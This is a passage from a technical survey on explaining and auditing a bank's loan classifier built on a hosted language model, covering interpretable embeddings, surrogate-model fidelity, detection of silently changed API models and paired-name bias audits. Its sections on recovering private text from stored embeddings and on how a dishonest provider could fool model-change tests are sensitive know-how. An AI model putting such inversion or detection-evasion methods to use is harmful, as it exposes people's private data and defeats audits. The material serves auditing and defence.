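A much smaller code is easier to read but loses more information. *ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026) compresses embeddings into 16 yes-or-no features, about six of which are active in a typical document. People work out what each feature means by reading the documents that have it. In 127,600 news items, the features produced 12,174 different combinations, which partly depended on the random starting point of the training. These combinations matched some existing labels for topics, events and entities better than labels for emotion or evaluation. A loan assessment is closer to an evaluation, so the compression may drop distinctions the bank cares about.

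Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, instead build embeddings whose coordinates have a readable meaning from the start. A language model writes thousands of yes-or-no questions, and small regression models learn to predict the answers from an ordinary embedding. Each coordinate of the new vector is the answer to one question. The finest level had 13,914 questions, but a level with 3,462 performed almost as well on similarity, clustering and search, and gave people far fewer questions to check. Oda and colleagues did not test classification. A bank that trained a classifier on these answers could report a coefficient for "Does the text mention a late payment?", but this would explain the new classifier, not the one already in use. The answers are also predictions. Performance peaked when any probability above 0.3 counted as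 a "yes", and Oda and colleagues warn that people may disagree with some of the answers if the threshold is too low.

The bank can also remove a direction after naming it. Karvonen and Marks needed open-weight models to edit race out of a model's activations, but here the bank handles the text embedding before the classifier does, so its engineers can edit it. They could estimate a direction from pairs of notes that differ only in the race that the applicant's name suggests, remove it from the embeddings, and count how many decisions change. If many do, the classifier depended on that direction, though not necessarily on race alone.

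### Recovering text from its embedding

An embedding retains enough of a note's wording that others can sometimes reconstruct it. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which trains one model to guess the text behind a vector and a second to improve the guess. The second model embeds the guess, compares the result with the target vector, revises the wording and repeats. Its strongest setting recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, as Elaasar and Lopes (2026) recount in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*

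Elaasar and Lopes applied vec2text to newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of revision. For text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general instructions and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages exactly, apart from capitalisation and surrounding spaces. Training the attack took about 62 hours on five GPUs. The health prompts were often formulaic ("What are the symptoms of..."). We can't tell how much the attack gained from guessing common phrases, because there was no comparison that withheld the embedding. However, more rounds or a wider search might recover more, and an inexact reconstruction can still contain a name or a diagnosis.

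Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, in which a language model proposes sentences and the attacker gradually learns to map their own encoder's vectors onto the target's. The attacker needs no leaked pairs of text and embedding, only the ability to query the target encoder. Anyone with an account can query a commercial encoder.

The bank already has its own notes, so the risk is that outsiders obtain stored vectors and recover the text. Explanations may give the bank more vectors to store. The full loan note has 159 characters, about twice the length of the texts that Elaasar and Lopes tested, and would probably be harder to recover exactly. But a Shapley calculation also embeds fragments such as sentences A and B alone, which have 75 characters, close to the length they tested. Vectors for individual tokens would be riskier still. Anyone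 with the embedding matrix can match input token embeddings to their tokens, and *ctELM* (2026) cites work that recovered text from the context-dependent token vectors of BERT, an older encoder.

Adding noise to the vectors makes it harder to reconstruct the text from them, but *TextCrafter* (2025) notes that it can also make a classifier trained on them less accurate. It would also make small attributions harder to measure. For the altered notes, it is simpler for the bank to calculate the scores, keep them, and delete the vectors.

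## Explaining a closed model through an open one

The bank can't read GPT-6 Astra's log-probabilities or activations, but it can read both in gpt-oss-120b. Its engineers could run the loan note through the open model, find that sentence A had the largest effect, and offer this as the explanation of GPT-6 Astra's answer. The open model would be a surrogate, a model people study in place of one they can't inspect. Researchers often use surrogates too. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found unspoken bias in hosted models but could trace bias to a direction in the activations only in open ones.

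An explanation of an open model's answer applies to a closed model only if both reach the answer for similar reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski and colleagues measured how often they do.

### Agreement on answers, reasons and internals

The researchers compared eleven models. They ran Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on their own hardware. They used an API for three larger Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They left out Claude and GPT-5 because those models return no log-probabilities. The results therefore don't cover models like GPT-6 Astra, for which the bank most needs a surrogate.

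The main test used the 3,270 true-or-false questions in BoolQ. For each model, the researchers computed the log-odds $\ell$ of "true" against "false" and the leave-one-out attribution $\phi_i$ of each sentence. For a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, they defined

$$F_{\text{pred}} = \text{corr}\left(\ell_S,\, \ell_T\right)^2, \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = \text{corr}\left(\phi_S,\, \phi_T\right)^2$$

The first correlation covers all the questions, and the second covers every deleted sentence in every question. Each result is an r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight line fitted to the other model's numbers explains. Mechanistic agreement is the same calculation for an internal signal, such as attention weights. A fourth measure, cross-prediction, tests whether the surrogate's internal signal predicts the target's attributions.

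The table gives medians over pairs of models. The attention columns use only the open models' attention, and the last of these columns compares that attention with the attributions of all the models.

| Task and unit deleted | Predictions | Attributions | Attention | Attention predicting attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
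| WinoGrande (fill in a blank), sentences | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| RACE (school reading tests), sentences | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.044 |

RACE has four possible answers, so its row uses a generalisation of r² whose size isn't comparable with the other rows.

An r² of 0.451 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. The median was lower, at 0.404, for the 30 pairs with an open surrogate and a hosted target, which is the bank's situation. Choosing a surrogate from the target's own family raised the median slightly on BoolQ, from 0.393 to 0.450, but there were only three such pairs, all Llama models.

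The figure for single words is so low that the bank shouldn't present words highlighted using an open model as a hosted model's reasons. The drop from sentences to words was just as large between open models, whose results repeat exactly (r² fell from 0.399 to 0.165), so random variation on the servers doesn't explain it.

### How much of the agreement is real

Two models can have similar attributions without responding to the content of a sentence. For example, deleting the question moves most models away from the answer they gave. To estimate this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, from questions where each model had given the same answer. After shuffling, the r² between the two models' attributions was 0.175, nearly all of it from the question segments. On the passage sentences alone, r² was 0.404 before shuffling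 and 0.017 after, so the models do agree about content.

Noise also limits how high r² can go. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same model, then

$$F_{\text{attr}} \le \rho_S\,\rho_T$$

The lowest limit was 0.913, for the pair GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Correcting every pair for its own limit raised the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so most of the disagreement is a real difference between models.

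Two models' predictions can correlate strongly just because both models are usually right, so comparing this correlation with the one between their attributions needs care. Suppose two models give log-odds near +10 when "true" is correct and near −10 when "false" is correct, and each varies around those values independently with a standard deviation of 5. Among questions with the same correct answer, one model's log-odds then don't help predict the other's. But if half the questions have each answer, r² over all the questions is $(100/125)^2 = 0.64$. Correlations between attributions aren't inflated in this way, because each attribution is the difference between the log-odds before and after a deletion, which cancels the offset between "true" and "false" questions.

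Separating the questions by their correct answer removes most of the advantage of predictions:

| Questions included | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models are right, they agree more about which sentences mattered than about how confident to be, but keeping only correct answers narrows the range of the log-odds, which by itself lowers the r² for predictions. The paper's summary that models often agree on the answer but disagree on the reason is partly a result of pooling these cases with the others, as Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge. Attributions still transfer imperfectly, since an r² between 0.5 and 0.56 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

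Pooled predictions are a good guide to choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs of models, the rank correlation between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions was 0.94. Ten of those pairs include the smallest Qwen model, which agreed poorly with all the others, so the correlation may be lower among plausible surrogates.

A surrogate is much less useful for predicting the effect of new instructions. On 400 logic problems from ANLI, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt with each of ten alternatives and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. The r² between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was 0.838 for their predictions under the original prompt, but only 0.095 for the shifts. Across all pairs of models, the average r² for the shifts was 0.092. If the bank wants to know how a revised lending policy will affect GPT-6 Astra's decisions, it should test the policy on that model.

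### Attention agrees but predicts little

Attention weights are similar across the open models, and even the smallest Qwen model attends to much the same text as the larger ones. But this doesn't show that the models work alike, since attention in one model explained 0.2% of the variation in another model's BoolQ attributions. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion" because the signals that need the most access agree best across models but poorly predict the effect of deleting a sentence.

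That comparison puts attention at some disadvantage, because attributions can be negative and attention weights can't. A sentence that counts strongly against an answer could get as much attention as one that counts strongly for it. When the researchers ignored the sign, mean attention explained 20% of the variation in the size of attributions across all segments, and 14% across passage sentences. So attention contains some information about how much a sentence matters, but almost none about which answer it favours. The result also depends on how one combines attention from different layers. A method called rollout, which follows attention through the whole network, gave scores almost uncorrelated with those from simple averaging.

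The distance that a deletion moved an open model's final vector did better than attention, explaining 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions on passage sentences. The evidence is therefore stronger against attention than against internal signals in general. Chlenski and colleagues did not test activation patching or sparse features, so we still don't know whether a direction like the one Karvonen and Marks found for race would play the same role in a closed model.

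### When Qwen finds GPT-4o's sentence

The bank can't judge from an average r² whether to trust the explanation of one particular decision. Chlenski and colleagues therefore tried to identify the questions on which an open model's explanation is likely to hold. They used what they call support, the largest attribution that any sentence in the passage has in favour of the surrogate's own answer. If the loan table came from a surrogate, the support would be 1.79, from sentence A.

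They ranked the BoolQ questions by support in Qwen 2.5-14B and checked how often its most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's:

| | Top third by support | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and GPT-4o have the same top sentence | 82% | 47% |
| r² of attributions on passage sentences | 0.57 | 0.14 |

In the top third, picking a sentence at random would match GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. Much of the 82% match rate therefore requires no language model. The pattern held for all six hosted models and with Llama 3.1-8B as the surrogate. Pairs of hosted models did no better, agreeing with each other on 78% of Qwen's top third and 49% of the rest.

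Ranking by the surrogate's confidence did not work, because an answer can be confident without depending on any single sentence. For Qwen, the median match over the six targets was 57% on the most confident third and 61% on the others.

Qwen answered "true" to more than 80% of the questions in the top third, because deleting sentences gives none of them credit for a "false" answer that rests on missing information. Ranking by support would therefore help the bank little when the model refers a loan because the note omits the applicant's income.

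Surrogates are also weak at explaining mistakes they don't share. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two shared a top sentence on only 40% to 49% of the high-support questions, about the same as on the rest. When both gave the same wrong answer, they shared a top sentence on 66% to 80%. Applicants often challenge a decision because they think the model made a mistake, and an open model that gets the case right would be least informative about such mistakes.

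### A proxy with 90% fidelity

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, report much better results. They wanted to avoid paying for the thousands of calls that LIME and KernelSHAP make to an expensive model, and found that explanations from a small open model kept over 90% of the fidelity at 90.5% lower cost. Their procedure screens the proxy before using it:

1. Take up to 50 inputs on which the two models give the same answer, and explain each input with both models.
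2. Test whether the proxy's explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own, with 95% confidence. If they don't, reject the proxy for this task.
3. For each new input, use the proxy's explanation if the two models give the same answer. Otherwise, pay to explain the target directly.

Proxies that passed the first-stage test met the 90% standard 98.9% of the time on average, but for some tasks the test also rejected up to a quarter of the adequate proxies.

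The saving depends on how many explanations the bank needs. Screening can take 50,000 calls to the target (1,000 altered versions of each of 50 inputs), so it would never save money if the bank had only one applicant's note to explain. The 90.5% saving also seems to assume that running a proxy on local hardware is free. The reported savings for GPT-4o, averaged over three tasks and two explanation methods, come to 90.5% on that assumption and about 87% if the bank pays API prices for the cheapest proxy.

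### Whether the two results conflict

The two groups use "fidelity" to mean different things. Chlenski and colleagues compare the attributions directly. Liu and colleagues take the simple formula that LIME or KernelSHAP fits to the proxy and measure how often it predicts the target's answer on altered inputs. On sentences from film reviews, a LIME formula fitted to Qwen 2.5-7B predicted GPT-4o's answers 89.6% of the time, compared with 91.7% for one fitted to GPT-4o itself. The "over 90%" figure is the first rate divided by the second, which is about 98% in this case.

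A formula can predict a model's answers well and still give the wrong attributions. If the effects in the loan table add up, the log-odds of "refer" stay above zero in all 16 versions of the note, so the model always answers "refer". The lowest value, 0.20, comes from the version that contains only sentence C. Suppose a proxy starts from log-odds of 1 for the empty note, adds 1.5 for the steady job and subtracts 0.3 for the missed payment. Its log-odds never fall below 0.7, so it also answers "refer" every time. Its fidelity would be 100%, but its attributions would wrongly show that the applicant's steady job had counted against her and her missed payment had helped.

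In real tests, deleting many words at once does change some answers, but a formula that always predicted the original answer would still be right whenever the answer stayed the same. Its score would be a useful baseline for figures like 89.6%.

Screening explains another part of the difference. The hardest subject in the tests by Liu and colleagues was high-school chemistry, where models often gave different answers. Without screening, LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5-7B predicted GPT-4o's answers on altered questions 58.6% of the time. Keeping only the questions on which the two models agreed raised this to 73.4%. GPT-4o's own explanations scored 80.4%, so screening moved the proxy from 73% of that figure to 91%. Even this comparison may flatter the proxy, because the 80.4% covers all the questions, including those that screening removed. (The formal test in the first stage avoids this problem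 by comparing both models on the same inputs.)

The closest match in the data of Chlenski and colleagues is the subset of BoolQ questions that both models answer correctly, about 72% of the total. Restricting the comparison to this subset raised the median r² for attributions from 0.451 to 0.586. Screening by answers therefore helps on both measures, but the attributions themselves remain far from 90% agreement.

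The findings are compatible, but nobody has computed both measures on the same data. Liu and colleagues have released their models' answers and first-token scores for every altered input, so someone could calculate the r² between attributions without paying for new calls.

Which measure matters depends on the purpose. Liu and colleagues used proxy explanations to decide which examples to cut from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Across eight tasks, they removed an average of 55% of the examples using the proxy's explanations, 60% using GPT-4o's own, and 46% by deleting at random. The proxy achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own explanations did, which is worthwhile for saving money on prompts. But an applicant who wants to know why the bank referred her case needs the attributions for her own note to be right.

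### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

The bank could also train a small model to imitate the target instead of choosing an existing open one. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) propose ProtoSurE, which compares each sentence of a text with a set of typical sentences and adds up the contributions to each label. It needs only texts and the target's labels. With 128 examples from one set of hotel reviews, it matched 96.5% of the target's answers. Across four open models and four datasets, its average agreement with the target was 89.6%.

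Again, two models that agree on labels may do so for different reasons. Wei and colleagues also tested the explanations by deleting the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest. On GPT-4o-mini, it did only slightly better than other methods. It scored 0.005 on how much such deletions affected the prediction, while GPT-4o-mini's explanations of its own answers scored 0.004. The standard version of ProtoSurE also learns from the target's gradients, which a closed model doesn't provide. Leaving them out lowers label agreement by less than one percentage point.

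Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, trained a surrogate for longer answers. It learns to give a low score, called an energy, to prompts and responses that belong together. A second network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that best fit a given sentence of the response. Training takes 20,000 calls to the target, after which explanations need no more calls. LIME used 1,000 calls per prompt in their tests, so the surrogate needs fewer calls in total when explaining more than 20 prompts.

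The surrogate's explanations were not clearly better than those of much simpler methods. The researchers had Llama 3.1-8B write short biographies from lists of facts. They then checked whether a sentence still appeared when the model saw only the facts an explanation had selected, and whether it disappeared without them. On their preferred measure, based on logical entailment, the surrogate scored 0.108, text-only LIME 0.131 and plain string matching 0.060. On a measure of similar meaning, string matching scored 0.240 and the surrogate 0.023. Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational, not causal, since a fact can be associated with a sentence that the model would have written without it.

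### Checks at each level of access

With text-only access, the bank can first compare each surrogate's labels with the target's and discard surrogates that often disagree. To test a remaining surrogate's explanations, the engineers make two copies of each of a set of past notes. They delete the sentence that the surrogate ranks highest from one copy and another sentence of similar length from the other. If the explanations also apply to GPT-6 Astra, the first deletion should change its answer more often. To distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 5% with 80% power, the engineers need about 73 notes for each kind of deletion. Notes close to the boundary between "refer" and "approve" are best, because deletions rarely change a clear-cut answer. A positive result supports the surrogate's explanations on average, not the one for a particular applicant.

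If the target returns log-probabilities, the engineers can measure $F_{\text{attr}}$ on their own application. Measuring it on 200 four-sentence notes takes 1,000 calls. They should calculate r² separately for notes that both models refer and notes that both approve, and compare each value with the one they get after shuffling the attributions. They can also check whether the top sentences match more often when the surrogate's support is high. If so, they could use the surrogate's explanations for the high-support notes and run the deletions on the target for the rest. However, explaining one decision directly on the target would take only five calls for a four-sentence note, so the surrogate is worth using only for long files or large numbers of decisions.

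A claim about the surrogate's internals may not hold for the hosted model, so it needs a separate test there. Suppose the engineers remove a direction for race from gpt-oss-120b's activations and some of its decisions change. They can then swap the names on those applications and check whether the hosted model's decisions change too. If they do, that is evidence that both models respond to the same signal, though they may process it differently.

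Only someone with white-box access to both models can check that last possibility, by making the same intervention in each. The provider is best placed to do this. OpenAI could also measure how well gpt-oss-120b's attributions match GPT-6 Astra's on common tasks and publish the r². This would help customers decide when to rely on the open model without giving them any log-probabilities.

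## Detecting a change in the hosted model

An explanation holds only for the model that made the prediction, whether the engineers get it from a surrogate or by deleting sentences from the hosted model's input. Suppose the bank refers the loan application in March, and in June the applicant asks why. The engineers delete sentence A, which mentions the missed payment, and the answer hardly changes. Either the missed payment never mattered much, or the model hosted under that name has changed since March. Chlenski and colleagues found differences this large even between closely related Llama models.

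### How a model changes behind the same name

A provider can send requests for one model to a different model. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a model with twice as many parameters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and two others in which the model's name stayed the same. The version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts three times in 2025. That same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

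Hosts of open-weight models also compress them by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 16. This saves memory but slightly changes the outputs. A reseller of model access can route some or all of a customer's requests to a cheaper model and charge for the expensive one.

### Comparing samples of text

With text-only access, the engineers can collect answers at two different times and test whether they come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test using 25 short passages from Wikipedia. They ask for about ten continuations of each passage from the API and as many from a reference. For an open-weight model, the reference can be the published weights. For GPT-6 Astra, it has to be answers that the bank saved earlier. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are the two collections, the statistic is

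$$D = \bar k(Y, Y) + \bar k(Y', Y') - 2\,\bar k(Y, Y')$$

where $\bar k$ is the average number of positions at which two continuations of the same passage have the same token. This works like the energy distance that Rauba and colleagues used, but it counts matching tokens instead of comparing embeddings. For one-word loan answers, $D$ equals $2(p-q)^2$, so a fall in the probability of "refer" from 0.90 to 0.60 gives 0.18. Shuffling the answers between the collections shows how large $D$ gets by chance.

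The test detected quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%, using about 250 continuations from each of the two sources being compared. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one API call per prompt, but they also need a local copy of the model. They send 100 ordinary user questions to the API and have the local copy answer each one 100 times. The local copy then scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. Let $r_i$ be the share of local answers that score below the API's answer to a question. If the models are the same, the API's answer is just one more draw, so $r_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With the $n$ values sorted from lowest to highest, the statistic

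$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

grows as they depart from an even spread.

The method asks ordinary questions only once, so a provider would find it hard to recognise as a test. However, it detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral no more often than it raised false alarms. Its power, averaged over different shares of substituted traffic, was 0.05 for these versions, compared with 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models. It was less easily misled by trivial differences than the test from Gao and colleagues, which flagged one host every time when that host dropped the space at the start of every answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the power of that test fell from 1.00 to 0.21.

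### Tracking one token's log-probabilities

Log-probabilities make the same job far cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They repeat this ten times for each of the two periods they want to compare. Rounding on the server makes the values fluctuate, so they average them for each token and compute

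$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_t - \bar a'_t\right|$$

where $\bar a_t$ and $\bar a'_t$ are token $t$'s average log-probabilities in the two periods and $m$ is the number of tokens seen. If a token is missing from one list, they give it the lowest value on that list. A shuffling test again shows whether $S$ is larger than chance.

One token is enough because fine-tuning or quantization typically changes weights throughout the network, which affects the answer even to a meaningless prompt. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models and compared three methods:

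| Method | Tokens per test | AUROC | Smallest share of weights removed that it detected reliably | Hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text test from Gao and colleagues | 49,000 | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 220,000 | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 48 | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking's lead in AUROC over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so its clearest gains are in cost and in sensitivity to small changes. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods detected LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning, poorly, probably because it changes the weights so little. In one small Qwen model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

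The method's main weakness is that few endpoints (models as served by a particular provider) support it. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities.

### Models that return only text

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues recovered much of this sensitivity from text alone, using prompts for which the model's two likeliest tokens are almost exactly tied. If the logits differ by $\Delta$ and the temperature is $T$, the first token's share of the two is

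$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

Suppose an update moves $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises from 0.500 to 0.505, and detecting the difference would take about 157,000 calls per version. At a temperature of 0.01, $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and about 20 calls are enough. The loan note would be useless here because its log-odds of 2.20 make "refer" practically certain at low temperatures before and after the update.

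To find suitable prompts, they send random one-token inputs three times each at a temperature of zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. Each later check takes 15 calls, three for each of five prompts. On small changes to nine open models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while the text test from Gao and colleagues reached 0.88 for $67. It detected even a single step of fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.87.

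The bank can't use this method on GPT-6 Astra, which has no adjustable temperature. The method also failed on two gpt-oss endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first visible token came after the hidden text.

Two other methods from 2026 work at ordinary temperatures, though they aim to detect a different model rather than a small update. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. Models have characteristic preferences, so 50 answers to each of five prompts give a recognisable profile. A chi-squared test on each prompt gives a p-value $p_j$, and these combine into

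$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right]$$

A single prompt can be enough to detect a change. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005, whereas their average would be 0.40. In tests on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the method distinguished nearly all pairs. Miao and colleagues estimated that a check costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for four models, once 5,000 reference answers have been collected.

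The check also raises an alarm when only the settings change. GPT-6 Sol failed every check after Miao and colleagues gave it a persona or a long piece of neutral context. Such an alarm is useful because a new system prompt can also invalidate the bank's explanations, but the alarm doesn't identify the cause.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to be unaffected by such settings. It uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows, keeping only those the model answers the same way each time, right or wrong. Other models often give different answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the test used 224 questions, and the model contradicted its own earlier answers on 1.3% of them. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%, so the test flags a model only if its disagreement rate is significantly higher than that. One reseller's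 "Claude Sonnet 4.6" disagreed with the original answers on 43.8% of the questions.

Across six combinations of role prompts, temperatures and retrieved text, this method detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the right model. The test from Gao and colleagues also detected all 60, but raised 29 false alarms. Checking GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. The bank could run both 2026 tests on its model. If the pick-from-a-list test raises an alarm and the factual one doesn't, a small update or altered settings are more likely than a different model.

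### What surveys of real endpoints found

| Survey | Endpoints | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 offering Llama models | 11 differed from Meta's published weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues, over four months in 2025 | 189 returning log-probabilities | 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 23 days, published 2026 | 53, mostly cheap | 8 changed |
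| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 28 from resellers | 7 inconsistent with the official model |

Another survey, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined resellers that offer models in regions where the official service is unavailable. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. They caution that a fingerprint matching another model is evidence of substitution but does not prove it.

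These surveys mostly cover open-weight models and resellers, so the bank shouldn't apply their rates to a model it buys directly from OpenAI. The 2025 survey, which counted only large shifts, found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, the true rate of such shifts could still be as high as about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

Providers rarely help determine whether a hosted model has changed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in 2025, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

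### Where text-only detection fails

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for ways a dishonest provider could escape detection, including quantization. Classifiers trained to distinguish four models' text from that of their 8-bit versions were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks were little better at detecting quantization, since an 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original.

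Mixing models also makes a change harder to detect. If a provider sends a share $s$ of requests to a substitute, the difference between the answer distributions is multiplied by $s$, and the statistic $D$ by $s^2$. In the loan example, a substitute that handled a fifth of the calls would reduce $D$ from 0.18 to 0.0072. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of answers with those of an 8-bit model, the power of the test from Gao and colleagues fell to about 5%, the false-alarm rate.

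The newer tests have narrowed this gap. In simulations where the substitute was a completely different model, Fang and colleagues detected mixing 95% of the time once the substitute handled 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. They didn't run these simulations with quantized substitutes, which would be harder to detect.

A provider can also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The cheapest tests are the easiest to recognise, because few real customers send the letter "x" every hour. Log-probabilities don't solve the problem, since the provider can return genuine ones for the same prompts. This matters much less for a bank that mainly worries about unannounced updates by an honest provider than for a customer of an anonymous reseller.

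### Proofs that need the provider's help

The simplest remedy is to use a pinned version, a model whose name includes a date or version number and which the provider promises not to change. The name alone doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, and the promise may not cover the serving software or last indefinitely. The Mistral model that Together AI redirected had a version number in its name, although the company announced the switch in its changelog.

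A provider could also sign a record of each call, containing the model version, the settings and fingerprints of the input and output. The signature would prove that the provider made the record and that nobody had altered it since, but not that its contents were true. Still, if the applicant sued, the provider couldn't name a different model without contradicting its own record.

Trusted hardware offers stronger evidence. The processor runs the model in an isolated area, computes a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, the first token took 16% longer to arrive, but total output fell by only 3%. A model spread over many processors might slow down more.

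The bank could not check the fingerprint against GPT-6 Astra's weights, because OpenAI doesn't publish them. It could still check whether the June fingerprint matched the March one, which is what it needs to know before reusing an explanation. The guarantee depends on the hardware being secure, and doesn't cover anything that happens outside the isolated area, such as a system prompt added beforehand.

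Cryptographic proofs do not require trust in the hardware. They show that an output follows from a particular input and a fixed set of weights, without revealing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues reported in 2025 that one such system, zkLLM, took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a busy service. TOPLOC, a method based on hashing, requires much less computation but also needs the provider's cooperation.

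The bank cannot rerun the old model after the provider withdraws it, even with proof that the model has changed. The engineers should therefore run the deletions on the day of the decision and store the results with the loan file.

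## Auditing an application built on a hosted model

If the applicant disputes the decision, she may not be satisfied with deletion results that the bank itself produced and stored. An outside auditor could check them and also compare many decisions to look for problems that wouldn't show up in a single file. The auditor's findings would depend on their level of access, and nobody in the loan example can see everything.

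| | Provider (OpenAI) | Developer (the bank) | Outside auditor | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and raw reasoning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Text sent to the model and returned | Yes | Yes | If the bank agrees | Her own note |
| Rules and thresholds applied afterwards | No | Yes | If the bank agrees | No |
| Other applicants' decisions and repayments | No | Yes | If the bank agrees | No |
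| Ability to test altered notes | On the model alone | On the whole application | If the bank agrees | No |

A regulator may be able to demand the bank's records rather than request them. Either way, the bank can disclose how its own part of the application works but can't give access to the internals of GPT-6 Astra. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call access to code, documentation, data and deployment details "outside-the-box access". Sometimes this information matters more than the model's internals, for instance when a rule in the bank's code refers a loan regardless of the model's output.

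### Testing mortgage decisions with paired inputs

An audit by paired inputs compares two versions of the same case that differ in one respect. For the bank, it could work like this:

1. Take a sample of past applications.
2. Make two copies of each, one with a name typical of White Americans and one with a name typical of Black Americans.
3. Run both copies through the whole application, in random order.
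4. Count the pairs in which the bank would approve only the first copy ($b$) and those in which it would approve only the second ($c$).

With $n$ pairs, the disparity and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Tripathy and Buckmann ran a lending audit of this kind with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Gemma-3-12B approved 409 applications with White-associated names and 407 with Black-associated names.

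These totals don't show how many decisions depended on the name. Perhaps only two did, but $b$ could also have been 52 and $c$ 50. In that case, 102 applications would have received a different answer under the other name, with the effects nearly cancelling out, and the 95% interval for the disparity would run from about −1.2 to 1.5 percentage points. An audit should therefore report $b$ and $c$ as well as the gap between the rates.

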